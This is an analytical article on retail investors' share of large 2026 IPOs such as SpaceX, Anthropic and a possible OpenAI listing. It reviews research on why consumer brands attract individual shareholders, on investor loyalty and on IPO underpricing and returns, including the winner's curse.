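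In the third quarter SpaceX made its first quarterly profit as a listed company, $4.4 billion, and its revenue was 161% higher than a year earlier. But shareholders had already paid a high price for that growth. At its share price on 4 December, SpaceX was worth about $1.8 trillion. That was almost 85 times Carter's estimate of its annual profit after tax, which assumes its third-quarter profit margin and the revenue it forecasts for early 2027.

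The release on 8 December covers up to 797.6 million shares. They were worth about $105 billion at the 4 December price, more than SpaceX raised in its IPO. Their owners don't have to sell, and many have already had chances to sell other shares, so the size of the release is a poor guide to how many will be sold.

For almost eight weeks, individuals who bought in the IPO could sell their shares while most insiders could not. The highest prices came in that period. But individuals could use this advantage only by selling quickly, which brokers discourage and a company looking for loyal shareholders does not want.

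### One vote a share

SpaceX sold Class A shares in its IPO. These carry one vote each, while its Class B shares carry ten. The two classes vote together on most matters, but Class B shareholders alone elect a majority of the board.

SpaceX warned investors that Musk, who owns shares of both classes, would be able to control the outcome of shareholder votes. He can choose a majority of the directors while he holds most of the Class B votes, and the rest while he holds most of the votes overall. SpaceX is therefore a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempt such companies from some requirements meant to protect other shareholders.

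Individuals received about 1% of the company in the IPO, and a smaller percentage of the votes because of the ten-vote shares. Institutions that bought in the IPO have the same weak voting rights. No number of new individual shareholders could outvote Musk, so, unlike at Tesla, he doesn't need their support.

If Tesla and SpaceX agreed to merge, Tesla's board would have to persuade small shareholders to approve the deal, but Musk could decide SpaceX's shareholder vote by himself.

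## Why consumer brands attract individual investors

Research mostly supports Friar's remark that "it helps when you're a consumer brand". People are more likely to own shares in a company whose products they use, and a Finnish study gives good evidence that being a customer is part of the cause. SpaceX fits the remark less well, because individuals ordered more than $100 billion of its shares in June and hardly any of them will ever buy a rocket. Publicity can attract investors even without a product. Few customers ever buy a company's shares, and liking a product doesn't make its maker's shares a good investment.

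### Four explanations

People may buy shares in a well-known brand simply because they have noticed it. Nobody can compare all of the thousands of stocks available, and people can't pick one they have never heard of.

Individual investors may also be more comfortable with consumer brands, because people tend to trust what is familiar and may feel that a company they see every day is safer than one they don't.

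Individual investors may learn something useful about a company by being its customers. Peter Lynch, who became famous running a Fidelity mutual fund, told small investors, "If you like the store, chances are you'll love the stock."

Finally, they may buy shares out of loyalty, much as a football fan buys a scarf.

These explanations overlap, but they predict different behavior.

| Explanation | Who should buy | What they should do afterwards | How their shares should perform |
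|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Anyone who has recently seen the company's name, customer or not | Nothing in particular | Badly, if many people buy at once |
| Familiarity | Customers, neighbors and employees | Hold for a long time | No better than other shares |
| Learning | Customers | Sell when the product gets worse | Better than other shares |
| Loyalty | Customers, especially long-standing ones | Hold, even when others sell | No better than other shares |

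Investors who buy out of familiarity or loyalty suit a company that wants patient shareholders. Of the four reasons for buying, only having learned something about the company would make them better investors.

### Stocks that people have noticed

The economist Robert Merton set out the standard theory in *A Simple Model of Capital Market Equilibrium with Incomplete Information* (1987). Each investor in the model knows about only some stocks and buys only those, but is otherwise rational. If few people know about a company, those few must hold all of its shares, and so bear more of its particular risk than they would like. They do this only if the price is low enough to promise them an extra return, which Merton calculated as:

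λ = δ × x × σ² × (1 − q) / q

Here q is the fraction of investors who know about the stock, x is the company's share of total market value, σ² measures the risk specific to that company, and δ measures how much investors dislike risk.

The last part of the formula, (1 − q)/q, matters most for a brand. When q rises from 10% to 20%, it falls from 9 to 4, so the company can sell its shares for noticeably more. When q rises from 90% to 95%, it falls only from 0.11 to 0.05. An obscure company therefore has more to gain from becoming known than a household name, which has already had most of the benefit. The higher price also means that new shareholders can expect a lower return.

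Stock returns fit this prediction. Fang and Peress (2009) found in *Media Coverage and the Cross-section of Stock Returns* that stocks with no press coverage earned higher returns than heavily covered ones, after adjusting for the usual risk factors. The difference was larger among stocks with high individual ownership.

Two studies link how well known a company is to who owns its shares. Gustavo Grullon, George Kanatas and James Weston found in *Advertising, Breadth of Ownership, and Liquidity* (2004) that companies with larger annual advertising budgets had more shareholders, both individual and institutional. Laura Frieder and Avanidhar Subrahmanyam used consumer survey data in *Brand Perceptions and the Market for Common Stock* (2005) and found that institutions held a smaller percentage of companies with well-recognized brands, which left more for individuals. These results are compatible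 because a company can have more institutional shareholders even if institutions hold a smaller percentage of its shares.

Both findings are correlations. A company that can afford to advertise is often doing well in other ways, and some of its shareholders would have bought without seeing an advertisement. The brand study also counts every shareholder that isn't a reporting institution as an individual, the same shortcut that makes Tesla's retail ownership hard to estimate.

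In Merton's model, people follow a few stocks closely and ignore the rest. *All That Glitters* (Barber and Odean, 2008) argues that investors also buy on impulse when a stock catches their eye. This should affect buying more than selling, because buyers have thousands of stocks to choose from, while most individuals sell only what they own. The average household in the paper's largest set of holdings records owned about four stocks.

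They tested this with trading records from three American brokerages between 1991 and 1999. They couldn't observe attention directly, so they looked for days when a stock was in the news, had just risen or fallen sharply, or was trading far more than usual. For each group of stocks, they subtracted sales from purchases and divided by the total number of trades.

Customers of the large discount brokerage made about 65 purchases for every 35 sales in the 5% of stocks with the most unusual trading volume (net purchases of 29.5% of trades). In the tenth of stocks with the least volume, they made about 41 purchases for every 59 sales (net sales of 18%). They also bought nearly twice as often as they sold after a stock had one of the worst daily returns in the market, so they weren't just chasing good news. Professional managers, by contrast, did more of their net buying in stocks with low trading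 volume.

The contrast with professionals makes the attention explanation convincing, but it doesn't prove that news coverage caused the buying, because stocks weren't assigned to the news at random. Later evidence from Robinhood, the commission-free trading app, comes closer to showing a cause. *Attention-Induced Trading and Returns* (Barber, Huang and colleagues, 2021) tracked how many Robinhood users held each stock from May 2018 to August 2020. About half of Robinhood's users were first-time investors. On a typical day, ten stocks accounted for 35% of Robinhood users' net buying, compared with 24% for retail investors in general.

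Robinhood's "Top Mover" list showed the 20 stocks with the biggest price changes in either direction, but it left out companies worth less than $300 million. Barber and colleagues compared stocks just above that cutoff with stocks just below it that had moved as much. Users bought more of the stocks on the list, and because the companies were otherwise similar, the extra buying came from being on the list. When the app broke down, retail trading also fell most in the stocks getting the most attention.

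A famous consumer brand can draw individual investors' attention to a company, but so can a crash, a famous chief executive or the largest IPO in history.

### The local telephone company

When American regulators broke up AT&T's telephone monopoly in 1984, seven regional companies took over local service. Each AT&T shareholder received stock in all seven, so a shareholder in Ohio initially had no more reason to own the Midwestern company than the Californian one.

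Huberman (2001), in *Familiarity Breeds Investment*, looked at where the seven companies' shareholders lived at the end of 1996. Across 47 states and Washington, D.C., the local company had more shareholder accounts than any of the other six everywhere except Montana. On average, the local company had 63% more accounts than the next most popular company. Local holdings were also larger, at about $13,800 an account compared with roughly $9,600 for the other companies.

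Careful investors should own less of their local telephone company than of the others, because if the region's economy does badly, the company suffers and their jobs and house prices may too. Local investors didn't appear to be using inside knowledge either. People who know a company well should find reasons to sell as often as reasons to buy, but in every state the local company was at least as popular as the average outside company.

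Huberman concluded that people are optimistic about what they know, and found the same optimism elsewhere. In one survey, 803 American employees with retirement plans thought their own employer's stock was safer than a diversified fund of American stocks. German business students expected higher returns from German stocks than from American ones, while American students expected the reverse.

The telephone records show only that people who lived in a company's territory were more likely to own its shares. Familiarity explains this pattern well, but the records can't establish that being a customer was the reason. Residents also saw the company's vans, read about it in the local paper and knew people who worked there.

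### Customers who became shareholders

*Do Investors Buy What They Know?* (Keloharju, Knüpfer and Linnainmaa, 2012) is the study most directly relevant to Friar's remark. It combines Finland's central registry of every investor's holdings with records of which broker each person traded through. Eight of the brokers were listed companies for at least part of 1995 to 2002, so the data show whether a broker's customers owned its stock.

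On average, 18.2% of a broker's recent customers owned its shares, compared with 4.6% of other investors. Some people like bank stocks in general, but the same person was still more than twice as likely to own shares in a broker they used as in one they didn't.

Two mergers allowed Keloharju and colleagues to test whether being a company's customer causes people to invest in it. In 2000 and 2001, two Finnish insurance companies, Sampo and Pohjola, each announced a merger with an investment bank that had a brokerage business. The banks' customers became customers of the insurers' groups without choosing to. The researchers excluded anyone who already owned shares in either insurer, then compared these new customers with other investors before and after each announcement.

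The probability of buying the insurer's stock rose by 1.5 percentage points more among the accidental customers than among the other investors. Since the usual probability was 1.8%, becoming a customer almost doubled it. The other investors had seen the same news coverage, so publicity alone can't explain the difference.

Two mergers are a small basis for a general rule, and the effect includes that of any marketing the insurers sent to their new customers. The mergers are still the best evidence that a customer relationship can cause people to buy shares. For a company planning an IPO, it matters little whether some of the effect comes from its own marketing.

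Findings about brokers may not apply to other products, because brokers' customers are already investors and may get a sales pitch for the broker's own stock. The researchers therefore also studied car owners around Helsinki. Among Ford owners, 0.34% held shares in Ford's Finnish subsidiary, compared with 0.19% of people who didn't own a Ford. Among Saab owners, 5.92% held shares in Metso, the parent of the Finnish company that assembled many Saabs, compared with 3.38% of people who didn't own a Saab. Owning a Ford did not predict holding Metso shares, nor did owning a Saab predict holding Ford shares, so car enthusiasts' interest in car stocks alone doesn't explain the pattern.

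A consumer brand can make its customers more likely to own the company's stock even if few of them do. Ford drivers were nearly twice as likely as other people to own Ford stock, but only about one in 300 of them did.

### Knowledge or affection

Keloharju and colleagues found that customers' purchases and sales of broker stocks performed no better than other investors', and that customers showed no special foresight around earnings announcements. This suggests that using a company's services did not teach customers anything that helped them trade its stock. Lynch's advice may still work for someone who also studies the company's accounts.

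There is better evidence for loyalty. Customers were less likely to sell their broker's stock, and awareness can't explain that, because everyone who owns a stock already knows it exists. Longer-standing customers were also more likely to own the shares. Investors who had not used a broker in the past year had an 8.6% chance of owning its stock, compared with 13.3% for new customers, 19.0% for those who had stayed for more than six months, and 14.2% for people who had recently left.

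The orders customers placed suggest they were willing to trade the stock at prices similar to other people's, so a higher estimate of its value probably doesn't explain why they held on. The researchers concluded that many customers got some satisfaction from owning the stock, apart from any profit. An extreme case is the Green Bay Packers, an American football team with more than 100,000 shareholders. The stock has never paid a dividend, and holders can sell it only back to the team, for a fraction of what they paid.

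Keloharju and colleagues inferred this by ruling out other explanations, because trading records don't show why people trade. The link was about as strong for institutions as for individuals. Perhaps fund managers have brand loyalties too, and the result weakens the idea that affection for a brand is unique to small investors.

The study found a weaker effect in the other direction, from owning shares to becoming a customer. A new customer would be worth more to a company than the share purchase itself.

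### Attracting buyers and rewarding them

A company may get individuals to want its shares and still leave them worse off. *In Search of Attention* (2011), by Zhi Da, Joseph Engelberg and Pengjie Gao, studies this using Google searches for a company as a measure of public interest. Professionals have specialized data terminals, so people who look up a stock on Google are mostly individuals.

For large samples of American stocks from 2004 to 2008, the researchers compared each week's searches with the typical level over the previous eight weeks. After an unusual rise in searches, stocks tended to outperform similar stocks by about 0.3% over the next two weeks. Almost all of that gain disappeared by the end of the year.

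The effect was much bigger in IPOs. Companies that people searched for unusually often in the week before listing rose about 17% on their first day, compared with about 11% for the others. Among the heavily searched companies, those with the largest first-day gains tended to do poorly over the rest of the year. The sample has fewer than 200 IPOs, and searches may partly reflect excitement that institutions shared. But we would expect this pattern if individuals rushed to buy at the opening and pushed the price too high.

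Advertising has a similar effect. In an LSE blog post about his later study, Dong Lou reported that when companies advertise more, individuals buy more of the stock and its price rises, but its subsequent returns are lower. The study also found that companies tended to advertise more before their executives sold shares and less afterwards, which suggests that some managers know about the effect and use it.

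The stocks with the biggest daily percentage jumps in the number of Robinhood users who held them lost an average of 4.7% over the next month, relative to the market and similar factors. In the 45 most extreme cases, where the number of holders rose at least 750% in a day, the loss was almost 20%. But Robinhood users' holdings as a whole did about as well as standard benchmarks.

These numbers may not apply to OpenAI, because Barber and colleagues found the losses only among companies worth less than $1 billion. Pushing up the share price of a $1 trillion company takes far more money, although only a small part of its shares may be available to trade in the first weeks.

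People who receive an allocation in an IPO own shares before the first morning's rush of buying by people who have seen the excitement on the news. SpaceX's shares rose and then fell in their first weeks, which is consistent with this, though one company can't confirm a statistical pattern.

### Rockets, card readers and sandwiches

SpaceX shows that individuals will order shares in a company without using its products. Its only large consumer businesses when it listed were Starlink and X. If Starlink's 10.3 million subscribers had placed all of the retail orders, they would have asked for an average of nearly $10,000 of stock each, which is implausible. Attention explains the demand far better. SpaceX had televised rocket launches, Musk's following, months of coverage of a record IPO, and many potential buyers who had already made money from Tesla.

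Anthropic is a milder example, because it has long earned most of its revenue from businesses and Claude is much less well known to the public than ChatGPT. Individuals still received nearly 20% of its shares. Heavy demand from institutions helped push up the price, so the sale isn't by itself a measure of retail enthusiasm, but Anthropic was evidently able to sell billions of dollars of shares to individuals with only a modest consumer business.

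Many of Square's business customers were only one or two people. A café owner who used the card reader all day knew the product as well as any consumer, and could decide alone whether to buy the shares. Whether a company sells to businesses or consumers therefore matters less than whether individuals have a relationship with it. Only about 0.7% of Square's sellers bought shares, which is low but roughly in line with the figure for Finnish Ford owners.

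Jersey Mike's is the clearest example of a consumer brand among recent IPOs. Anyone can understand a sandwich shop, and a customer can judge the food as well as a fund manager can. But people didn't have to be customers to buy its shares, so its share sales to individual investors can't show whether customers were more eager to buy than other investors. To find out, someone would have to match the brokers' lists of buyers with the chain's customer records.

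Ritter, the IPO scholar, told Roberts that only consumer-facing companies are likely to treat an IPO as a branding opportunity. This claim about companies' motives is easier to accept than Friar's claim about buyers. A sandwich chain can gain customers from the publicity around its IPO, but a manufacturer of industrial valves gains very little from becoming known to people who will never need one. Ritter also said he knew of no correlation between retail investing and the success of an IPO.

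A consumer brand does not guarantee that customers will be loyal as investors. When Vonage sold shares to its customers in its IPO, some refused to pay for them after the price fell on the first day.

### ChatGPT users as shareholders

OpenAI has become less of a consumer company since Friar spoke, with businesses' share of its revenue rising from a little over 40% to more than half. The rest of its revenue is less than $25 billion a year, or at most about $21 for each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, most of whom pay nothing.

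This has the least effect on whether investors notice the stock. People know ChatGPT's name regardless of who OpenAI's paying customers are, and an IPO at around $1 trillion would be in the news for weeks. But by Merton's reasoning, OpenAI has little more to gain from recognition, since nearly every investor has already heard of it. A retail allocation can't introduce the company to the public the way an IPO might introduce a regional restaurant chain.

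Familiarity with a product may encourage people to invest even when someone else pays for it. The accidental customers in Finland had not chosen their insurer, yet they became more likely to buy its stock. People who use ChatGPT because their employer bought it might respond the same way, although no study has tested this for workplace software.

The change in OpenAI's revenue most weakens the argument that customers learn about a company by using its product. A subscriber can tell whether ChatGPT's answers have improved, but not whether large companies are renewing their contracts or whether OpenAI can afford to burn $45 billion in a year. A user who likes ChatGPT may therefore be a worse judge of OpenAI's stock than a customer who likes a sandwich chain is of that chain's stock. Even customers who could see more of a company's business, such as those of the Finnish brokers, did no better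 than other investors.

Loyalty is the hardest to predict. ChatGPT is only four years old, and many people also use Claude or Google's Gemini. In Finland, the link between being a customer and owning the stock was about a quarter weaker among investors who used more than one broker. Free users can also switch at no cost. But some people are attached to ChatGPT, and OpenAI needs only a small percentage of its 1.2 billion users to buy shares.

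Suppose 0.7% of OpenAI's weekly users bought shares, the same proportion as among Square's sellers, and spent an average of $870 each, the maximum possible average for Square's buyers. Then 8.4 million people would invest about $7.3 billion, close to 10% of a $75 billion IPO. The total could easily be lower, since many users live in countries where OpenAI may not offer shares, and many have no savings to invest.

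Timing also limits how much the brand can help the IPO itself. Among Finnish car owners who later bought stock in their car's maker, the median wait between the two purchases was more than four years. A customer may have about a week to order shares in an IPO. People who like ChatGPT could become OpenAI shareholders by buying on the exchange over several years, without placing many orders at the offer price. Orders during that week will depend more on publicity, and SpaceX had plenty of it without reserving any shares for Starlink subscribers.

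## Whether companies and small investors gain from retail allocations

Individuals who get IPO shares at the offer price usually make money on the first day, because most IPOs are underpriced. They make less than the published average returns, since they get few shares in the IPOs that rise most. The company's gains are harder to show. Companies hope that individual shareholders will keep their shares when the price falls, buy more of the company's products and defend it in public, but the evidence for these benefits is thin and partly contradictory.

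### Holding on when the price falls

Scott Coyle runs Click Capital Markets, which helps supply retail brokerages with IPO shares. He told Roberts that individuals are "stickier" shareholders than institutions, whose algorithms often sell off a stock when it does poorly. Coyle's business depends on companies believing this, but Ritter, the IPO scholar, agreed with him.

Individuals' trading in SpaceX mostly fits that description. They bought more shares than they sold every day until 7 August, according to data from Vanda Research, a firm that tracks retail trading, reported in Reuters' *Retail investors sold SpaceX shares for first time on Friday* (2026). They bought heavily on 5 August, when the stock fell 13.6% after SpaceX's first earnings report. On 7 August they sold slightly more than they bought, as the price recovered to around the offer price. Some had probably been waiting to break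 even.

But these figures don't show whether the people who received IPO shares kept them. Apex Fintech Solutions, which handles trades for retail brokerages, reported that traders bought $2.4 billion of SpaceX stock around its debut and sold $1.8 billion, according to Axios' *How SpaceX's arrival impacts the stock market* (2026). Presumably some of the sellers had just received an allocation, while others were day traders who had bought that morning. There appear to be no published figures on how long individuals kept their allocated shares.

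Brokers' penalties for quick resale may also make individuals look more patient than they are. The penalties can include a permanent ban, the Miami Herald reported, while large funds face looser conditions. If individuals sell less than hedge funds in the first month, the threat of a ban may be as good an explanation as loyalty.

Individuals do sell in bad markets. McGeever (2026), in *SpaceX lockup expiry to test retail’s iron stomach*, reported that two of the three largest days of retail selling in technology stocks on Citadel Securities' platform came in a single week around the end of July. Many individuals had invested with borrowed money that summer, and borrowers may have to sell before prices recover. They may keep their shares in a company they admire and sell everything else, as Tesla's shareholders seem to have done in 2022, but a company can't count on that loyalty.

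Patient shareholders are also of limited benefit to a company, because it already has its money from the IPO and loses nothing directly when one investor sells to another. A high share price does help if the company later pays for something in stock. In June SpaceX announced that it would buy Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, for $60 billion in shares. That would take about 324 million new shares at $185 each, or about 444 million at $135. In SpaceX's first weeks of trading, individuals held close to a fifth of the shares available to trade, so a rush to sell could have made such a deal noticeably more expensive.

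### Customers who were given stock

Square never published a comparison of the merchants who bought its shares with those who didn't. Researchers have studied how owning shares affects customers, using customers who received free stock.

*The Effect of Stock Ownership on Individual Spending and Loyalty* (Medina, Mittal and Pagel, 2021) uses data from Bumped, an American app that paid users in stock. Users linked their bank cards and chose a favorite company in each of 34 categories, such as groceries or coffee. When they spent money at a chosen company, they received 0.5% to 2% of the amount in its shares.

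People who sign up for such an app may already be planning to spend more. But Bumped kept its users on a waiting list for an average of four and a half months, then opened accounts in batches at times users couldn't predict. This let the researchers compare each user's spending just before and just after the account opened. Among 9,005 users, spending at the chosen companies rose by about 40%, or $23 a week, from an average of $56. It stayed high for three to six months, and spending elsewhere did not fall measurably.

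The 40% rise is large, but Bumped was paying people to shop at those companies, so the figure reflects the effect of the rewards as well as of ownership. Medina and colleagues argue that a 2% reward is too small to explain the rise. They add that users who earned larger rewards did not respond more strongly, and that each dollar of stock was associated with about $20 of extra spending, compared with $3.51 for each dollar of cashback in an earlier study.

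Evidence from a promotion comes closer to isolating the effect of ownership on spending. When they opened their accounts, 1,371 users unexpectedly received about $10 of stock, on average, in a company such as McDonald's or Chevron. Their spending at that company roughly doubled, but the increase was only about $1 a week because most people rarely visit any one chain.

Bernard, Cade and Hodge (2018), in *Investor Behavior and the Benefits of Direct Stock Ownership*, ran a stricter test and found less evidence that companies benefit. They gave 280 graduate business students at three universities a $20 investment each, randomly assigned to either Starbucks or one of three companies that don't sell coffee (Microsoft, Procter & Gamble and 3M). About three months later they collected the students' card records. The Starbucks shareholders had not spent significantly more at Starbucks than the others,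 and they were not significantly keener to have its drinks at a school event that someone else was paying for.

The researchers had registered their hypotheses and methods in advance, so they couldn't search the data for a flattering result and present it as the main one. They found a larger effect among students who bought a lot of coffee and tea, and Medina and colleagues cite the study for that finding. But that larger effect disappeared without the students who bought ten or more drinks a week. The researchers also tested 18 combinations of personal characteristics and outcomes. Three were significant at the 10% level, and about two would be expected by chance.

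The two studies may not conflict. An extra $1 a week, as in the Bumped promotion, comes to about $13 over three months. Bernard and colleagues had calculated that 90 students would be enough to detect a difference of $30. Their sample was larger and could detect a smaller difference, but it might still have missed one of $13. Owning a little stock probably makes some customers spend slightly more, but much of the 40% increase at Bumped was probably due to the rewards.

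A company that sells shares to its customers should expect a smaller benefit than one that gives them away. Part of the effect in these studies may be gratitude, and Bumped's grants came with a message thanking users for choosing the company. People who buy at the offer price have received no gift, and they may be annoyed if the price falls. In Finland, people who received a broker's stock as a gift were more likely to become its customers, but people who inherited it were not, which suggests that the giver's recommendation mattered more than the shares.

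### Political allies and public trust

AT&T, the former telephone monopoly, is the classic example of a company using small shareholders politically. Ritter told Roberts that AT&T cultivated them as allies to limit regulators' interference. When a regulator cuts telephone rates, customers gain at shareholders' expense, and shareholders can vote and write to their representatives. Rate cuts are therefore less popular when millions of customers also own shares.

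In 1951 AT&T became the first company with a million shareholders, and by the early 1980s it had about three million. It kept its monopoly for decades, but it also provided reliable service and did important defense work, and one company's history isn't enough to determine how much its shareholders helped. The government sued to break the company up in 1974 and succeeded, so having millions of shareholders did not protect AT&T when the case against it was strong.

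To test the political effect directly, Bernard and colleagues asked the students in the Starbucks experiment how likely they were to vote for a $15 minimum wage, after telling them that opponents thought it would hurt companies with many low-paid workers. Starbucks shareholders were about as likely to support it as the other students, but said they would feel more uncomfortable voting for a measure that harmed Starbucks. The effect on the minimum wage question was stronger among Americans and older students, but these were the other two of the three subgroup results, so the same doubt applies.

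The experiment also comes closest to testing Friar's idea that owning shares builds trust. The students rated how much they agreed that they had a good feeling about Starbucks, trusted it, and admired and respected it. Average ratings did not differ significantly between Starbucks shareholders and the other students. Shareholders were also no more confident that the company's financial statements were accurate, though they had looked up information about it more often.

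That is a fairly weak test of Friar's claim. The stake was only $20, the students already had opinions about Starbucks, and its stock returned just 1.4% during the study, so they had little reason to be pleased or angry. A larger investment in a newer and more controversial company might change more minds, in either direction. Vonage's customers, who lost money on their shares almost at once, are unlikely to have trusted the company more afterwards.

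Survey results are more positive. Among Bumped's users, 68% said they felt more loyal to the companies whose stock they received, and 40% felt a more positive attachment. But these people had chosen an app that pays in stock, and the survey had no comparison group. Loyalty to a restaurant chain also differs from trust in a technology. None of this research measured whether owning a company's shares makes people trust its whole industry, as Friar hopes it will for AI.

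### Why banks sell shares cheaply, and to whom

The benefit to investors is easier to measure. In *Initial Public Offerings*, Ritter (2026) counts 9,343 American IPOs from 1980 to 2025, whose shares rose by an average of 19.0% on their first day of trading. The companies raised $1.19 trillion, and would have raised $250 billion more by selling at first-day closing prices. Economists have two main explanations of why companies and their banks accept the lower prices, and both explain why banks prefer institutions to individual investors.

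Lawrence Benveniste and Paul Spindt argued in 1989 that large investors who have studied a company can help banks work out what it is worth. But these investors want to pay as little as possible, so they have a reason to hide their enthusiasm.

Suppose a bank expects to price an IPO at $20, and a fund has good reason to think the shares are worth $24. If the fund tells the bank this and the bank raises the price to $24, the fund gains nothing. If it keeps quiet and gets 100,000 shares at $20, it gains $400,000. The bank therefore has to let the fund gain more than $400,000 by answering honestly. It could raise the price only to $22 and give the fund 250,000 shares, for a gain of $500,000. The company then receives $2 a share more than if the fund had kept quiet, and gives up the other $2 in exchange for the information.

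If this is right, banks should raise the price only part of the way when they hear good news, and those IPOs should rise most when trading begins. In Ritter's data, IPOs priced above their original range have indeed gained the most on the first day, an average of 50%, compared with 12% for those priced within the range and 3% for those priced below it.

Under this theory, individuals get few shares because their orders contain little information. An order for $1,000 of stock at whatever price the bank sets does not help the bank choose that price. Reserving shares for individuals also leaves the bank fewer to give funds as a reward, so it may have to underprice the rest by more.

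The second explanation, which Ritter argues for, is that banks underprice shares so they have something valuable to give their best clients. A fund that makes an easy profit on an IPO can reward the bank by sending it other business, for example by paying higher commissions than necessary on the fund's ordinary trades.

SpaceX's IPO shows how strong this incentive can be. Ritter calculated that it left $14.5 billion on the table on the first day, or $16.7 billion with the over-allotment shares (Tully, 2026, *The $17 billion mistake hidden inside SpaceX’s blockbuster IPO*). The previous record, set by Visa in 2008, was $5.9 billion. At the rate SpaceX paid its banks, raising another $14.5 billion would have earned them a little over $100 million in fees. Institutions made roughly $11 billion that day. If they returned 1% of that to the banks in extra commissions, the banks would earn as much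 from the low price as they would have from the additional fees.

Whether a large retail allocation hurts a company depends on which explanation is right. If banks use underpricing to get information from investors, the allocation does hurt the company, because it makes honest answers harder to get. If underpricing mainly rewards the banks' clients, the company can give the discount to the public at no expense to itself, and only the banks and their clients lose.

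Both are probably true to some degree, but the information argument fits SpaceX poorly because the company fixed its price before most investors placed orders, though its banks may have sounded out large funds privately beforehand. Selling a fifth of the offering to individuals therefore probably lost SpaceX little money, since it would have underpriced the shares by much the same amount if institutions had bought everything.

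A company can also avoid most of the discount by auctioning its shares, as Google did in 2004. Shares in the 23 American companies that used auctions between 1999 and 2008 rose by an average of 12.7% on the first day, according to an earlier set of tables by Ritter (2025), while those in other IPOs between 1999 and 2021 rose by 30.2%. An auction lets individuals bid on the same terms as funds, but if it works perfectly, the shares sell at full price and nobody gets a discount, including the company's customers.

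### The winner's curse

A small investor who orders shares in every IPO will earn less than the average first-day gain. Kevin Rock explained why in a 1986 paper, *Why New Issues Are Underpriced*. Some investors know which IPOs are good and order only those. Everyone else orders good and bad IPOs alike, and gets fewer shares in the good ones because the informed investors are also buying those.

Suppose half of all IPOs gain 20% on the first day and half lose 10%. A small investor orders $1,000 of shares in one of each kind. The good one is so popular that he gets only $100 of it, and he makes $20. Nobody else wants the bad one, so he gets the full $1,000 and loses $100. Altogether he loses $80 on $1,100, or 7.3%, even though the average IPO gained 5%.

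Economists call this the winner's curse, because getting all the shares you asked for is a bad sign. Rock used it to explain why IPOs are underpriced. Small investors who keep losing money will stop ordering, so if banks need their orders, they must set prices low enough for these investors to at least break even. In the example, with only $100 of the good IPO, the investor would break even only if its price doubled on the first day.

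A guaranteed allocation helps the investor by giving him more shares in the good IPO. The table shows his result if he still gets $1,000 of shares in the bad one.

| Amount he gets of the good IPO | Gain on the good IPO | Loss on the bad IPO | Overall return |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $20 | $100 | −7.3% |
| $135 | $27 | $100 | −6.4% |
| $300 | $60 | $100 | −3.1% |
| $500 | $100 | $100 | 0% |
| $1,000 | $200 | $100 | +5.0% |

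The investor earns the average return only if he gets as many shares in the good IPO as in the bad one. The second row shows that guaranteeing him one SpaceX share would barely change his result. Individuals received about 15% of the SpaceX shares they ordered, which is much closer to the top of the table than to the bottom.

A guaranteed retail allocation must hold even when demand is strong. SpaceX cut its planned allocation to individuals when institutions placed large orders. If companies generally give individuals fewer shares when institutional demand is strong and more when it is weak, a flexible retail allocation makes the winner's curse worse. A company could prevent this by committing to a fixed percentage in its prospectus.

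Even a firm commitment protects only people who take part in many IPOs. Someone who buys shares in a single company because they use its product gets whatever that one IPO returns, and the worst result in Rock's example is a full allotment of a bad IPO.

### What IPO buyers have earned

The average first-day gain comes largely from a few big winners. The median IPO since 1980 has risen by only 7.0%, according to Ritter, and almost 30% have fallen or not moved at all. In 2025 the average was a high 29.3% and the median 13.7%, but nearly a quarter of that year's 90 IPOs fell on their first day. Companies with at least $1 billion in annual sales have gained less, averaging 9.6% between 1980 and 2023.

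After the first day, IPOs have been poor investments. In a companion set of tables, Ritter (2026) reports that investors who bought at the first day's closing price earned an average of 19.1% over three years, 20.5 percentage points less than the overall stock market returned.

Excluding the bubble years of 1999 and 2000, IPO shares bought at the offer price returned an average of 44.2% over three years, 1.6 percentage points less than the market (Ritter's 2025 tables). An investor who received equal amounts of every IPO at the offer price and held them for three years would therefore have done about as well as someone who bought an index fund. The first-day discount has made up for most of the weak returns afterwards, and the people who profit most from it are those who sell early, which brokers tell individuals not to do.

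Companies with $1 billion or more in sales have done better than smaller ones, trailing the market by only 1.8 points over three years, even measured from the first day's close. That is somewhat reassuring for buyers of the 2026 giants, but few earlier companies of that size can have been priced as high as SpaceX, which was valued at almost 100 times its 2025 revenue at its offer price. Recent IPOs have done much worse than the long-run averages. According to JPMorgan data reported by Axios, the average IPO of this decade was 26% below its offer price after a year.

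Few IPOs have had large retail allocations. Robinhood offered its customers up to 35% of its IPO in July 2021, and the stock fell 8.4% on its first day, according to Fortune (2021). Another Fortune article (2021) raised the possibility that customers had received more shares because institutions wanted so few, as Rock's theory would predict. Robinhood also began selling its customers shares in other companies' IPOs, including those of Sweetgreen and Allbirds. Bloomberg's *Robinhood Gave Its Customers Access to IPOs That All Flopped* found that customers who still held these shares had lost money.

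The 2026 offerings started better. SpaceX and Anthropic both began trading above their offer prices, but SpaceX has since slipped below its own, and Anthropic has been trading for less than three weeks.

Ritter told Roberts that he knew of no correlation between retail investing and an IPO's success, and these cases are consistent with that. Banks have rarely given individuals such large allocations, so he had no large sample, and a modest effect in either direction could have gone unnoticed. But companies have no data to support a claim that their IPO will do better because individuals take part.

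### Selling to the public at a high price

Many people suspect that companies sell shares to the public so that early investors can sell theirs. Companies now stay private for longer, so venture capital funds and employees have often received most of the gains from growth before anyone else can buy shares. The Conversation's *SpaceX and OpenAI IPOs are unlikely to bring skyrocketing returns* (2026) made this point in April, two months before SpaceX listed.

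The usual reply is that most of the shares in these IPOs are new, so the money goes to the company and not to its early investors. That is true of the two largest IPOs, since SpaceX received the proceeds of its offering and Anthropic's founders sold only about 2% of the shares in its basic offering. Among Friar's precedents, Square is an exception because the shares it reserved for merchants came from an existing holder, though that holder was a charity.

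The money a company raises does not always pay for growth. According to Tully, SpaceX had already committed $62.6 billion of the roughly $86 billion it raised, partly to repaying a loan from Tesla and buying radio spectrum from EchoStar. That left about $23 billion for new spending on AI.

The reply also misses part of the objection, because existing shareholders gain from an overpriced IPO even if they sell nothing. Suppose a company is worth $100 million, but its IPO values it at $200 million before the new money. It sells $50 million of new shares, so the new shareholders own 20% of it. The company is now worth $150 million, including the cash, and their 20% is worth $30 million. They have lost $20 million, which the earlier shareholders have gained. An underpriced IPO transfers value from the earlier shareholders to the new ones, so the price matters much more to small investors than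 who is selling.

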